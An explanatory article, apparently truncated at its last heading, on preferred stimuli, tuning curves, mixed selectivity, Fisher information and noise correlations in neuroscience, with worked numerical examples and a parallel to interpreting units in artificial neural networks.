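# Preferred stimuli and mixed selectivity: what a unit's strongest response leaves unexplained, in brains and in neural networks

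## What are a preferred stimulus, a tuning curve and mixed selectivity?

A neuron's preferred stimulus is the input that makes it respond most strongly. One cell in the visual cortex may respond most to a vertical bar of light, and another to a horizontal one. For much of the second half of the twentieth century, neuroscientists described single neurons mainly in this way, and they learned a great deal. In later recordings, especially from the frontal cortex of monkeys, they found many neurons whose activity depends on several things at once, such as what the animal sees and which task it is performing. This property is called mixed selectivity, and it has led many neuroscientists to doubt that a neuron's strongest response alone reveals much about what it contributes to the population around it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar dispute, because they often explain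 a part of a network by the inputs that activate it most.

A unit is one measured element of a brain or an artificial neural network. It can be a biological neuron, an artificial neuron, or a latent, which is one learned element of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents the activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A population is a group of units that a researcher analyses together, such as all the neurons recorded in one brain area.

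### Finding a preferred stimulus

To find out what a neuron responds to, physiologists place a fine electrode next to it and count its impulses, or spikes, while presenting one stimulus after another. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did this in their classic experiments on the cat's primary visual cortex. They first used small round spots, light or dark, which worked well on cells in the retina, but the cortical cells did not fire. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts how in 1958, after hours of recording from a single cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it into their apparatus and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the slide cast on the retina as it moved, not to the dot.

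Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, reported a more systematic search. They recorded several hundred units in 24 anaesthetised cats and based their account on 45 of those units, watching each for two to nine hours. They first used a small spot of light to map each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina where light could change the cell's firing. In most cells the field contained excitatory areas, where light raised the firing rate, beside inhibitory areas, where light suppressed it. One cell had an excitatory strip between two inhibitory flanks. A spot large enough to cover the whole field had no effect, because excitation and inhibition cancelled. A vertical slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long, lay along the strip and drove the cell strongly. When the slit was turned to the horizontal, it covered only a little of the strip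 and more of the flanks, and the cell did not respond.

So the layout of the receptive field explained the preferred stimulus here. But as in every such search, the experimenters could only find the best stimulus among those they tried. Hubel and Wiesel noted that their sample was small and that their method probably missed cells that fire little without stimulation.

### From one stimulus to a curve

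A tuning curve gives a unit's average response as a function of one variable, such as the orientation of a bar or the frequency of a tone. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, count a neuron as tuned if it responds most strongly to one value, or a narrow range of values, and less and less as the stimulus moves away from it. The preferred stimulus is the value at which the curve peaks, and the rest of the curve shows how the unit responds to other values.

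The variable need not be a stimulus. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the relations between the direction of two-dimensional arm movements*, trained four monkeys to move a handle from the centre of a board to whichever of eight surrounding lights came on. The lights stood 45° apart at equal distances, so the movements differed in direction and not in length. Of 323 cells in the motor cortex that were active during the task, 241 had a preferred direction, with firing that fell off gradually on either side of it. For about three quarters of these a cosine described the curve well:

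*D*(θ) = *b*₀ + *c*₁ cos(θ − θ₀)

Here *D* is the firing rate, θ is the direction of the movement, θ₀ is the cell's preferred direction, *b*₀ is its mean rate over all directions, and *c*₁ is how far its peak rate exceeds that mean. One cell had *b*₀ = 32.37 impulses per second, *c*₁ = 22.5 and θ₀ = 161°. The formula predicts about 55 impulses per second for a reach at 161°, about 10 for a reach the opposite way, and 32 for a reach at right angles to these, at either 71° or 251°. An observer who saw this cell fire at 32 impulses per second therefore could not tell which of those two directions the arm was moving in.

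Only one cell in the sample fired for a single direction out of the eight. Georgopoulos and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex has no separate set of cells for each movement, and suggested that many cells with overlapping curves produce a movement together. They also found 55 cells whose firing varied irregularly with direction and showed no preferred direction, which people tend to leave out when they describe the study. In this task, the direction of the movement and the direction of the force were partly correlated, so the curves could not show which of the two the firing depended on. Later studies did not resolve this. According to the 2022 review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, they linked motor neurons both to "high-level" features such as trajectory and speed and to "low-level" ones such as muscle force, and the links changed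 over time.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow turned the search for preferred stimuli into an explicit theory in *Single units and sensation*. He proposed that the single cell is the right level at which to explain perception, and that sensory systems represent the world as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible. In his theory, each neuron high in the system has a trigger feature, a pattern of events about as complex as those people have words for. Development and experience fit these features to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings. Perceiving something corresponds to activity in a small selection of these neurons, and a high firing rate means high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

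Barlow expected a whole scene to need many active cells, though only a small fraction of those available. He did not believe in one cell per percept, but he did hold that each cell's activity has a meaning that one can state without mentioning the other cells. People now dispute this claim. According to the review of single-neuron selectivity, it implies that a population should divide into subgroups, each specialised for a different variable.

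Tuning curves alone do not establish the doctrine. The broad curves in the motor cortex fit it poorly, since almost every active cell changed its rate for several directions of movement. Barlow was writing about perception, however, and a 2014 review, *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, raises objections from vision. A single neuron responds differently to repeated presentations of the same stimulus, and its activity correlates only weakly with the animal's decisions. On this view, one neuron's response is ambiguous unless an observer combines it with the responses of other neurons.

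### Units that respond to several variables

A tuning curve shows how a unit responds as one variable changes. To see how a unit responds when several variables change, experimenters compare conditions, each of which is one combination of the variables' values. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which an animal hears a tone and goes left or right depending on its pitch. Whether a correct move to the left or to the right earns the larger reward changes between blocks of trials. With two pitches and two reward contexts, there are four conditions. The table shows invented average firing rates, in impulses per second, for four imaginary units in such a task.

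| Unit | Low tone, left richer | Low tone, right richer | High tone, left richer | High tone, right richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pure (tone) | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| B: pure (context) | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| C: linear mixed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| D: nonlinear mixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Unit A has pure selectivity, which means that its response depends on only one variable, the tone. Unit B also has pure selectivity, but for context. Unit C has linear mixed selectivity, which means that its response is a sum of separate effects. A high tone adds 10 impulses per second whatever the context, and a richer right side adds 5 whatever the tone. Unit D has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Neither a high tone nor a richer right side changes its rate alone, but together they add 15 impulses per second, which no sum of separate effects can reproduce.

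For two variables with two values each, a single formula covers all these cases. Let *T* be 1 for a high tone and 0 for a low one, and let *R* be 1 when the right side is richer and 0 otherwise. Any unit's average rate is then

*r* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*R* + *b*₃*TR*

A unit is purely selective if only *b*₁ or only *b*₂ is nonzero, linear mixed if both are nonzero and *b*₃ is zero, and nonlinear mixed if *b*₃ is nonzero. Unit D is nonlinear mixed, with a *b*₀ of 5, a *b*₃ of 15 and the other coefficients zero.

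Units C and D have the same preferred condition and the same peak rate, so a description based only on their strongest responses would be the same for both. They differ only in their responses to the other conditions.

*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple circuit that could produce such units. Two neurons, one selective for the cue and one for the context, send signals to a third, which adds them and fires in proportion to how far the total exceeds a threshold. The third neuron can behave like unit C if either signal alone is enough to pass the threshold, and it behaves like unit D if it takes both. The same wiring can therefore produce either kind of mixing, and a threshold is enough to make the mixing nonlinear. Tye and colleagues, who are among the leading advocates of the mixed-selectivity account, hold that pure selectivity is the exception in the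 cortex and occurs mostly where sensory signals enter and where motor commands leave.

Whether a unit counts as mixed depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. The neuron is mixed with respect to those two variables, but it may be pure if the experimenter instead uses the value of the action, which combines them. The percentage of neurons in an area reported to show mixed selectivity therefore depends on both the neurons and the chosen variables.

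### Rows and columns

Each row of the table is one unit's response profile, its average response in every condition, and each column is the population's response pattern in one condition. Neuroscientists who work with preferred stimuli and tuning curves use the rows to study what each neuron responds to. Those who take the population view compare the columns to study how the patterns differ between conditions and whether other neurons could use the difference.

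The usual model of such use is a linear readout, which multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds the products and, in most versions, compares the total with a threshold. A simple downstream neuron could do roughly the same. For example, a readout might give units A and B a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, with a threshold of 25. Its totals for the four columns are then 10, 20, 20 and 30, so it switches on only for the high tone with the right side richer.

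Each column can be plotted as a point, with one axis for each unit's firing rate. For units A, B and C, the four points lie on a flat surface. Adding unit D moves one of them off that surface. The arrangement of the points affects what a readout can do, and many neuroscientists came to take it seriously because of a 2013 study of monkey prefrontal cortex by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues. Nancy Padilla-Coreano, interviewed for The Transmitter's *This paper changed my life*, recalled that people in her field used to count the neurons that responded to their cue, treat those as the important ones and ignore the rest.

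### The same practice in artificial networks

An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, so some mixing is, as Tye and colleagues remark, almost unavoidable whenever its inputs carry different signals. Researchers who want to explain such a unit still often begin as Hubel and Wiesel did. They run a large dataset through the network and collect the unit's top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most. If the network processes images, they may instead synthesise a picture by adjusting its pixels step by step to raise the unit's activity. They may also give the unit a label, a short description such as "dog faces" or "legal language", which a person or a language model usually writes after looking at the top examples. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) draw the parallel between the two fields and offer a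 lesson from neuroscience, that examining how individual neurons respond to particular inputs is often not enough to explain how a system computes. They also list mixed selectivity alongside polysemanticity, the response of one artificial unit to several apparently unrelated features, as a shared concern.

### Three questions about a unit

Much of the argument over preferred stimuli comes from treating three questions as one: what excites a unit, what an observer can infer from its activity, and how the network uses that activity.

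The strongest response only partly answers the question about excitation. In the table it is the same for units C and D, yet an observer can infer different things from them. Unit C has a different rate in each condition, so without noise an observer could identify all four conditions from unit C alone. From unit D the observer could recognise one condition but could not tell the other three apart. Real neurons are noisy, however, and variation from trial to trial may hide a difference of 5 impulses per second. Unit C would then be much less informative than its row suggests. What an observer can infer therefore depends on the unit's whole response profile and on the noise, neither of which can be determined from the height of the peak.

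The network's use of the activity depends on connections that the table does not show. If no other neuron receives signals from unit C, an experimenter can still decode the tone from it, but removing it will not change the animal's behaviour. Parker and Newsome argue that a neuron's selectivity does not by itself show that it has a particular role in perception. They list seven criteria that a set of neurons should meet before anyone claims such a role for it. Some concern information. For example, the neurons' firing should differ between the stimuli in the task reliably enough to account for the animal's precision. Another is that random fluctuations in firing, while the stimulus stays the same, should predict the animal's judgement on each trial. Meeting this criterion is stronger evidence that the animal uses the neurons' activity, but a neuron could meet it merely because its activity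 rises and falls with that of other neurons on which the judgement depends. Two further criteria require intervention. Stimulating the neurons, or otherwise interfering with their firing, should change what the animal perceives, and removing some or all of them should impair its perception, however slightly.

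## Why can a neuron matter most for stimuli it does not prefer?

A neuron's strongest response can be misleading even when the neuron depends on a single variable. Suppose a neuron responds only to the orientation of an edge and prefers vertical. Near the top of its tuning curve, the firing rate hardly changes when the edge tilts by a few degrees, so an observer who counts its spikes learns almost nothing about the tilt. On the steep flanks of the curve, the same tilt changes the rate considerably. An observer judging small tilts around vertical should therefore rely on neurons that prefer other orientations.

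### Fisher information

Fisher information puts a number on this argument. It measures how precisely an observer could estimate a stimulus *s* from a noisy response *r*, when the stimulus varies only slightly:

*I*(*s*) = average of [∂ ln *P*(*r* | *s*) / ∂*s*]²

*P*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of the response *r* given the stimulus *s*. The derivative is large if a small change in the stimulus makes the observed response much more or much less likely. The average is over all the responses the stimulus can produce.

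For a neuron with tuning curve *f*(*s*), the average spike count in a window of *T* seconds is *T f*(*s*). The simplest common model of the noise is the Poisson distribution, in which the variance of the count equals its average:

*P*(*r* | *s*) = [*T f*(*s*)]^*r* e^(−*T f*(*s*)) / *r*!

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

∂ ln *P* / ∂*s* = (*f*′(*s*) / *f*(*s*)) × (*r* − *T f*(*s*))

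where *f*′ is the slope of the tuning curve. The average of (*r* − *T f*)² is the variance of the count, which is *T f* for a Poisson neuron. Squaring the expression and averaging therefore gives (*f*′/*f*)² × *T f*, or

*I*(*s*) = *T f*′(*s*)² / *f*(*s*)

The slope in the numerator is the signal, and the rate in the denominator represents the noise. The slope is zero at the peak of the tuning curve, so the information is also zero there. Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, object to the term "preferred stimulus" partly because it encourages people to assume that a neuron conveys the most information about the stimulus that excites it most.

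The table describes a neuron with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) tuning curve, a peak of 50 spikes per second, a width (standard deviation) of 20° and no baseline firing, observed for half a second. The last column gives 1/√*I*, the smallest standard deviation that an unbiased estimate could have. It is used here as the threshold for noticing a change.

| Distance from preferred orientation | Rate (spikes/s) | Slope (spikes/s per degree) | Fisher information (per squared degree) | Threshold |
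|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50 | 0 | 0 | not finite |
| 10° | 44.1 | 1.10 | 0.014 | 8.5° |
| 20° | 30.3 | 1.52 | 0.038 | 5.1° |
| 28.3° | 18.4 | 1.30 | 0.046 | 4.7° |
| 40° | 6.8 | 0.68 | 0.034 | 5.4° |
| 60° | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 12.7° |

The neuron is most informative at √2 times the tuning width, or about 28° from its preferred orientation, where it fires at little more than a third of its peak rate. The tuning curve is steepest at 20°, but a Poisson neuron becomes less variable as its rate falls, which moves the most informative point outwards. A baseline of 5 spikes per second would add noise on the flanks and move that point back to about 26°. The neuron is more than twice as informative at 40°, where it fires about 7 spikes per second, as at 10°, where it fires 44.

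These thresholds are based on Fisher information, which concerns only small changes around a value the observer already roughly knows. As in the motor cortex, the same count fits two values, one on each side of the peak, and other neurons usually resolve this ambiguity. Yarrow and Seriès point out that a small or noisy population may fall well short of the precision the formula allows.

### Fine and coarse judgements of motion

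The slope argument predicts that when an animal has to distinguish two similar stimuli, its choices will depend most on neurons that prefer neither. Purushothaman and Bradley tested this in 2005 with monkeys that judged small differences in the direction of motion. They studied the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex where many neurons are tuned to direction. According to Jazayeri and Movshon's *Integration of sensory evidence in motion discrimination* (2007), the neurons most closely tied to the monkeys' choices had preferred directions quite far from both alternatives.

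The pattern is different when the alternatives are far apart. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, recorded 299 MT cells in four monkeys and found that when a cell fired more than usual, the monkey was more likely to choose that cell's preferred direction. The effect was modest on average but highly significant, and it appeared even when the display had no net motion. According to Jazayeri and Movshon's summary of the result, when monkeys judged between opposite directions, neurons tuned to either direction predicted choices better than neurons tuned at right angles to those directions.

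Both findings rest on correlations between firing and choice, which a neuron can show without contributing to the judgement. Zhao, Yates and colleagues (2020), in *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT*, call the meaning of such correlations "quite ambiguous" unless one also considers how the whole population's activity fluctuates. Laamerad, Liu and Pack (2023), in *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex*, found that these correlations in MT can reflect the movement the animal makes to report its decision.

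Jazayeri and Movshon studied the question by altering the stimulus. Their human subjects watched a field of moving dots for one second and pressed a key to report the direction. The alternatives were left and right in the coarse task, and 10° to either side of straight up in the fine task. On many trials, some of the dots also drifted together in another direction, too weakly for the subject to notice. This hidden motion should slightly raise the activity of neurons tuned to its direction, so its effect on the subject's answers indicates how heavily the brain weighs those neurons. Three people did each task, including one who did both, and each completed roughly 5,000 trials.

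In the coarse task, motion towards the alternatives influenced the answers most, and hidden motion at right angles to them had almost no effect. In the fine task, hidden motion 30° to 60° from straight up had the most influence, more than equally strong motion towards the alternatives would have had. The tested directions were 30° apart, too far to locate the maximum precisely, and for two of the three subjects the influence extended further out. The study also recorded no neurons, and any moving stimulus excites many broadly tuned cells, so the link from directions of motion to particular neurons is an inference.

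Still, an adaptation experiment supports the same conclusion. Hol and Treue (2001), whose work Jazayeri and Movshon describe, had people look at one direction of motion for a long time, which weakens the response of neurons tuned to it. People's ability to tell two similar directions apart suffered most when the adapted direction lay away from both. This experiment has a different weakness, because adaptation can also shift the neurons' tuning, so the impairment may not come only from their weaker responses. The recordings, hidden motion and adaptation agree, which is more persuasive than any of the three alone.

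This is all compatible with Barlow's account, in which a high firing rate signals that a neuron's trigger feature is present. Jazayeri and Movshon think something like it works for coarse judgements, where the most active neurons are also the most useful. For fine ones, they think the brain gives more weight to neurons tuned to either side of the stimulus.

### When the peak is the most informative part

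Most situations outside the laboratory offer more than two alternatives. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, asked which stimuli a neuron encodes best when any value of the variable is equally likely. They used a measure called stimulus-specific information. Before the neuron responds, the observer has some uncertainty about the stimulus, *H*(*S*), measured in bits. A count of *r* spikes reduces it by

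*i*(*r*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *r*)

The stimulus-specific information of *s* is the average of *i*(*r*) over the counts that *s* produces. It is high if *s* tends to evoke responses that few other stimuli could evoke.

For a model neuron with a Gaussian tuning curve 30° wide, this information was greatest 37° from the preferred stimulus when the noise was low. With four times as much noise, it was greatest at the preferred stimulus. A middling count might then come from a stimulus that usually evokes a weak response, if noise raised the count, or from one that usually evokes a strong response, if noise lowered it. A very high count is still unlikely to come from a stimulus far from the preferred one. The observer can therefore still tell the preferred stimulus from everything else, but can no longer make fine distinctions.

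Realistic neurons can fall on either side of this transition. Butts and Goldman took parameters from recordings in the primary visual cortex, where the average neuron fired 39 spikes at its peak. A neuron with these properties was most informative at the peak, and one that fired three times as much was most informative on the flanks. The neuron in the example above fires at most 25 spikes in its window. When it is considered alone and all orientations are possible, it may therefore be most informative about its preferred orientation, even though its Fisher information, which measures sensitivity to small changes in orientation, is zero there.

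Where a neuron matters most also depends on the other neurons in its population. Crickets have a set of four wind-sensitive neurons whose preferred directions lie 90° apart. Butts and Goldman calculated how much information the population would lose without one of them. At the noise level measured in the animal, the loss was greatest on the flanks of the missing neuron's tuning curve, because its neighbours already covered much of what it conveyed near its peak. At three times that noise, the loss was greatest where its curve crossed those of its neighbours, and only at five times the noise was it greatest at the peak. The same neuron considered alone was already most informative at its peak at three times the noise. Pooling responses across neurons averages out independent noise, which favours the flanks.

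The task can override all of this. In Butts and Goldman's simulations, a neuron that had to help distinguish two stimuli 6° apart was always most useful on the flanks of its tuning curve, however noisy it was. For stimuli 180° apart, it was always most useful near its peak. Their analysis is therefore compatible with the result of Purushothaman and Bradley, whose task also involved distinguishing similar stimuli.

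Some tuning curves have no peak. A neuron that signals loudness or pressure may fire more as the stimulus grows, until its response levels off. Yarrow and Seriès simulated such neurons and found that, with little noise, they were most informative about stimuli on the slope of the curve. With a lot of noise, they could only separate strong stimuli from weak ones. If the strong stimuli covered a wider range than the weak ones, a low spike count narrowed down the stimulus more than a high count did, so the neuron was most informative about stimuli to which it barely responded.

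### Neurons without any tuning

A neuron whose average rate is the same for every stimulus has no peak and no slope, so its Fisher information is zero everywhere. An observer who recorded only this neuron would learn nothing about the stimulus from its spike count. The neuron can still help if it has a noise correlation with a tuned neuron, meaning that their activity tends to rise and fall together across repetitions of the same condition, for example because both receive the same fluctuating input.

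Suppose neuron 1 fires 10 spikes on average for stimulus A and 14 for stimulus B, while neuron 2 fires 10 for both. On each trial, a shared fluctuation with a standard deviation of 3 spikes raises or lowers both counts equally, and each neuron also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 spike. All the noise is Gaussian, and the two stimuli are equally frequent. Subtracting neuron 2's count from neuron 1's cancels the shared fluctuation and leaves the 4-spike difference between the stimuli.

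| Readout | Standard deviation of the noise | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 alone | 3.2 | 74% |
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | 1.4 | 92% |
| The same subtraction, with counts from different trials | 4.5 | 67% |

In the last row, each count of neuron 1 is paired with a count of neuron 2 from another trial with the same stimulus. This shuffling leaves both tuning curves unchanged but destroys the noise correlation, and neuron 2 becomes a hindrance. Its contribution depends on both neurons together, so testing neuron 2 alone could not reveal it.

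The example exaggerates the effect because its noise correlation, ρ, is 0.9. With the best possible weights, an untuned partner of equal variance multiplies the information in neuron 1 by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 in the example but only about 1.01 when ρ is 0.1. Weak correlations matter more in large populations, because averaging reduces private noise but not shared noise. If 100 neurons have the same tuning and a noise correlation of 0.1 with one another, shared noise is a tenth of each neuron's variance but about 92% of the variance of their average. A group of untuned neurons with the same shared noise would then be valuable, because a readout could use them to estimate that noise and subtract it.

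The frontal cortex of monkeys contains neurons of this kind. In *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles*, Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues (2017) recorded many neurons at once while monkeys held a location in memory, then searched for small groups from which a linear decoder could best recover that location. Relatively few neurons were enough for nearly the best performance. These groups often included neurons that were poorly selective for the location but improved the decoding through their correlations with the others.

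Daume, Kamiński and colleagues (2024), in *Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons*, found a similar effect in 36 patients with electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. The patients memorised pictures from five categories, such as animals. Some hippocampal neurons, called category neurons, fired according to the picture's category, and some, called PAC neurons, followed a particular combination of slow and fast brain rhythms. A decoder using PAC neurons that were not also category neurons identified the category of the picture on view 26% of the time, not significantly better than the 20% expected by chance. A decoder using category neurons was right 73% of the time.

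Yet when Daume and colleagues decoded the category that a patient was holding in memory, adding single PAC neurons to the group improved the decoding. In the hippocampus, this improvement disappeared after they shuffled the trials. Given the 26% figure, the first test may have missed some weak tuning, but weak tuning would have survived the shuffling, so shared noise is the better explanation. In the amygdala, PAC neurons improved decoding even after shuffling.

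A neuron can also seem untuned only because the experimenter measured the wrong aspect of its response. *The brain's hidden code*, a summary published by eLife, describes cells in the auditory and frontal cortex whose firing had no obvious relation to the sounds the animals heard. The intervals between their spikes still carried information about the tone, the animal's response or both, so these cells do not need a noisy partner to be informative.

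Shared noise often makes decoding less accurate. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity* reports that a decoder estimated a mouse's position from hippocampal activity with a median error of 9.4 cm, which fell to 5.2 cm when shuffling removed the correlations. *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions* found a much smaller loss in MT and a neighbouring area, with thresholds differing by a median of 2.7%. *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* sets out the usual rule that positive noise correlations reduce accuracy when neurons have similar tuning and improve it when they have opposite tuning. This is because the noise looks like a change in the stimulus only when the tuning is similar.

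Even when correlated noise harms the population as a whole, its untuned neurons can still be useful. Suppose the example also included a second neuron with the same tuning as neuron 1 and the same common fluctuation. Averaging the two tuned neurons would give 74% correct answers, compared with 81% if their noise were independent, so here the correlation does harm. Subtracting the untuned neuron's response from that average would raise the figure to 95%, because the untuned neuron carries the shared noise but not the signal.

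All these gains depend on a readout with suitable weights. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* reports that, in the part of the rat cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, removing noise correlations improved a simple pooling of the neurons' responses by 44% on average but had no systematic effect on an optimally weighted sum. In the original pair, a downstream neuron that added the counts of neurons 1 and 2, instead of subtracting one from the other, would be right only 63% of the time, and would be right more often if it ignored neuron 2. An experimenter can fit a decoder to find out how well the best weights could perform, but this doesn't show which weights the brain uses.

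## What does a population gain when its neurons mix variables?

Many decisions depend on more than one variable. Suppose an animal must go left for a low tone and right for a high one in one context, and do the opposite in another. No weighted sum of tone and context determines the correct side. A downstream neuron that only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold can therefore solve the task only if some of those inputs combine tone and context nonlinearly.

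### Four neurons and four conditions

Let *a* and *b* be two variables that can each be 0 or 1. The table gives the responses of four imaginary neurons in the four possible conditions.

| Neuron | *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | *a* = 1, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *a* + *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *ab* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The neurons *a* + *b* and *ab* have the same preferred stimulus, since both respond most when *a* and *b* are both 1, but they add very different things to the population.

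A yes-or-no task assigns a yes or a no to each of the four conditions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks, including two that give every condition the same answer. A linear readout of neurons *a* and *b* alone can perform 14 of them. For example, weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 give a yes only when both variables are 1. The readout cannot perform the exclusive-or, which requires a yes when exactly one of the variables is 1, or its reverse.

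It fails because each neuron's responses in the two outer columns of the table add up to the same total as its responses in the two inner ones. The total is 1 for neuron *a* (0 + 1 in both pairs), 1 for neuron *b*, and 2 for neuron *a* + *b* (0 + 2 and 1 + 1). Any weighted sum of these neurons also has equal totals for the two pairs. For the exclusive-or, however, the readout's weighted sum must be above the threshold in both inner columns and below it in both outer ones, which is impossible if the totals are equal. Adding neuron *a* + *b* therefore leaves the number of splits at 14, and so would adding any number of other linear mixed neurons.

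Neuron *ab* breaks the balance, because its responses add up to 1 in the outer columns and 0 in the inner ones. With it, the readout can produce all 16 splits. For the exclusive-or it can compute

*a* + *b* − 2*ab*

which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four conditions, and compare the result with a threshold of 0.5.

Neuron *ab* has a negative weight here, as it must when the only inputs are *a*, *b* and *ab*. All three neurons are silent in the first condition, so the threshold must be above zero to give a no. Neurons *a* and *b* must each pass the threshold alone, so their combined input is at least twice the threshold. In the last condition, neuron *ab* must bring this total back below the threshold, so its firing counts against a yes exactly when its preferred stimulus appears. The same neuron would need a positive weight if the readout had to report that the variables are equal, so its preferred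 stimulus does not reveal which role it has.

Linear mixing, as in neuron *a* + *b*, can make a readout more accurate even though it doesn't increase the number of tasks the readout can perform. Suppose each neuron's response varies independently from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.25. The exclusive-or readout above is then right on 79% of trials. If it also receives neuron *a* + *b* and uses the best weights, it is right on 82%, because the extra neuron helps to average out the noise.

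### Why specialised neurons run out of dimensions

In the space of firing rates, the four conditions lie on a flat surface unless some neuron mixes the variables nonlinearly. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, use this geometry to explain the exclusive-or, which requires separating one diagonal pair of points from the other. No straight cut across the surface can do this. With a nonlinear mixed neuron, the points become the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can separate any group of corners from the rest.

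The gap between the two kinds of population widens as the variables take more values. If each of two variables has *k* values, there are *k*² conditions, but pure and linear mixed neurons can produce at most 2*k* − 1 independent response profiles. With four values each, the limit is 7 for 16 conditions, and with ten it is 19 for 100 conditions. Adding neurons raises the limit only if some of them mix the variables nonlinearly.

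Those neurons must also differ from one another. A hundred copies of neuron *ab* would make the readout less noisy but add only one dimension. Fusi and colleagues therefore argue that a high-dimensional population needs diverse neurons as well as nonlinear mixing.

They also argue that if each cell could serve only one task, a monkey would run out of prefrontal cells after learning two or three, because training on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled cells in that region. This is a good reason to expect neurons to take part in several tasks, but it does not show that they mix variables nonlinearly. A neuron could respond to the same object in every task and still be useful in all of them.

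Fusi and colleagues go further and write that the activity of a single mixed neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself". This claim is too strong for neuron *ab*, whose firing identifies one condition exactly. It is much more accurate for neurons that respond to many unrelated conditions, and Rigotti and colleagues found many such neurons in the prefrontal cortex.

### A memory task with 24 conditions

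In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues reanalysed recordings that Melissa Warden and Earl Miller had made while two monkeys remembered sequences of objects. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four objects and, after a delay, one of the other three. It had to remember both objects and their order through a second delay. In the recognition task, the monkey then saw a test sequence and released a bar if it matched the remembered one. In the recall task, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. There were 24 conditions, one for each combination of first object, second object and task.

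Many of the 237 neurons analyzed in the lateral prefrontal cortex mixed the variables nonlinearly. One responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only if C had come first. Describing the second neuron as "preferring object A" would leave out most of what determined its firing.

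Rigotti and colleagues first asked whether the population carries information that the usual test of selectivity misses. By that test, a neuron is selective for the task if its average firing rate over the 12 recall conditions differs from its average over the 12 recognition conditions. They added noise to every neuron's responses to make these two averages equal while preserving the differences between individual conditions, so that no neuron distinguished the tasks by the usual test.

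A decoder that used the whole population could still identify the task more often than chance. Its accuracy rose with the number of neurons, and it rose during the trial as the monkey had more to remember. The same held for the first and second objects when the researchers removed selectivity for those instead. Before any removal, decoding accuracy had peaked close to 100% for all three variables.

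Two imaginary neurons show how this can work. One fires when *a* and *b* are equal, and the other fires when *b* is 1. Neither neuron's average rate depends on *a*. But if both fire or both are silent, *a* must be 1, and if only one fires, *a* must be 0. An observer who sees both neurons can therefore infer *a*, even though neither neuron is selective for it.

A single linear readout could not do this perfectly. If every neuron has the same average rate in both tasks, so does every weighted sum of the neurons, and no threshold on that sum can separate all the recall conditions from all the recognition conditions. An observer can overcome this by combining several readouts, for example by first working out which of the 24 conditions is present. The removal experiment is therefore better evidence about what an observer could infer from the population than about what one downstream neuron could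 compute.

### Eight dimensions or twenty-four

The second analysis bears directly on what a linear readout can do. Suppose every neuron in the memory task had either pure or linear mixed selectivity. Each neuron's average rate would then be

*r* = constant + effect of first object + effect of second object + effect of task

The constant contributes one dimension. The first object has four possible values, but it contributes only three dimensions, because raising all four effects by the same amount is equivalent to raising the constant. The second object also contributes three, and the task, with its two values, contributes one. The total is

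1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8

Without nonlinear mixing, the neurons' rates across the 24 conditions would all be weighted sums of the same eight profiles, however many neurons there were. The other 16 dimensions can come only from nonlinear mixing. Without them, for example, a linear readout could not respond when object A came first in the recall task or object B came first in the recognition task, but not when the tasks were swapped, which is again an exclusive-or, here of the task and the first object.

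Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of the recorded activity from the number of ways to split the conditions into two groups that a linear readout could learn and then reproduce on new trials. In the delay after the second object, the estimate came close to the maximum of 24 for a large enough population. At that maximum, a linear readout can produce all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) splits. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity and as much noise as the real ones, the estimate stayed below 8. In the delay after the first object, when there were only eight conditions, the estimate for the recorded activity again came close to the maximum of 8, whereas an additive code could reach only 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

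Rigotti and colleagues found that most of the neurons responded in many conditions, and that those that responded in the fewest contributed little to the high dimensionality. They therefore ruled out the explanation that the population had a separate neuron for each condition, which could also produce 24 dimensions.

### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

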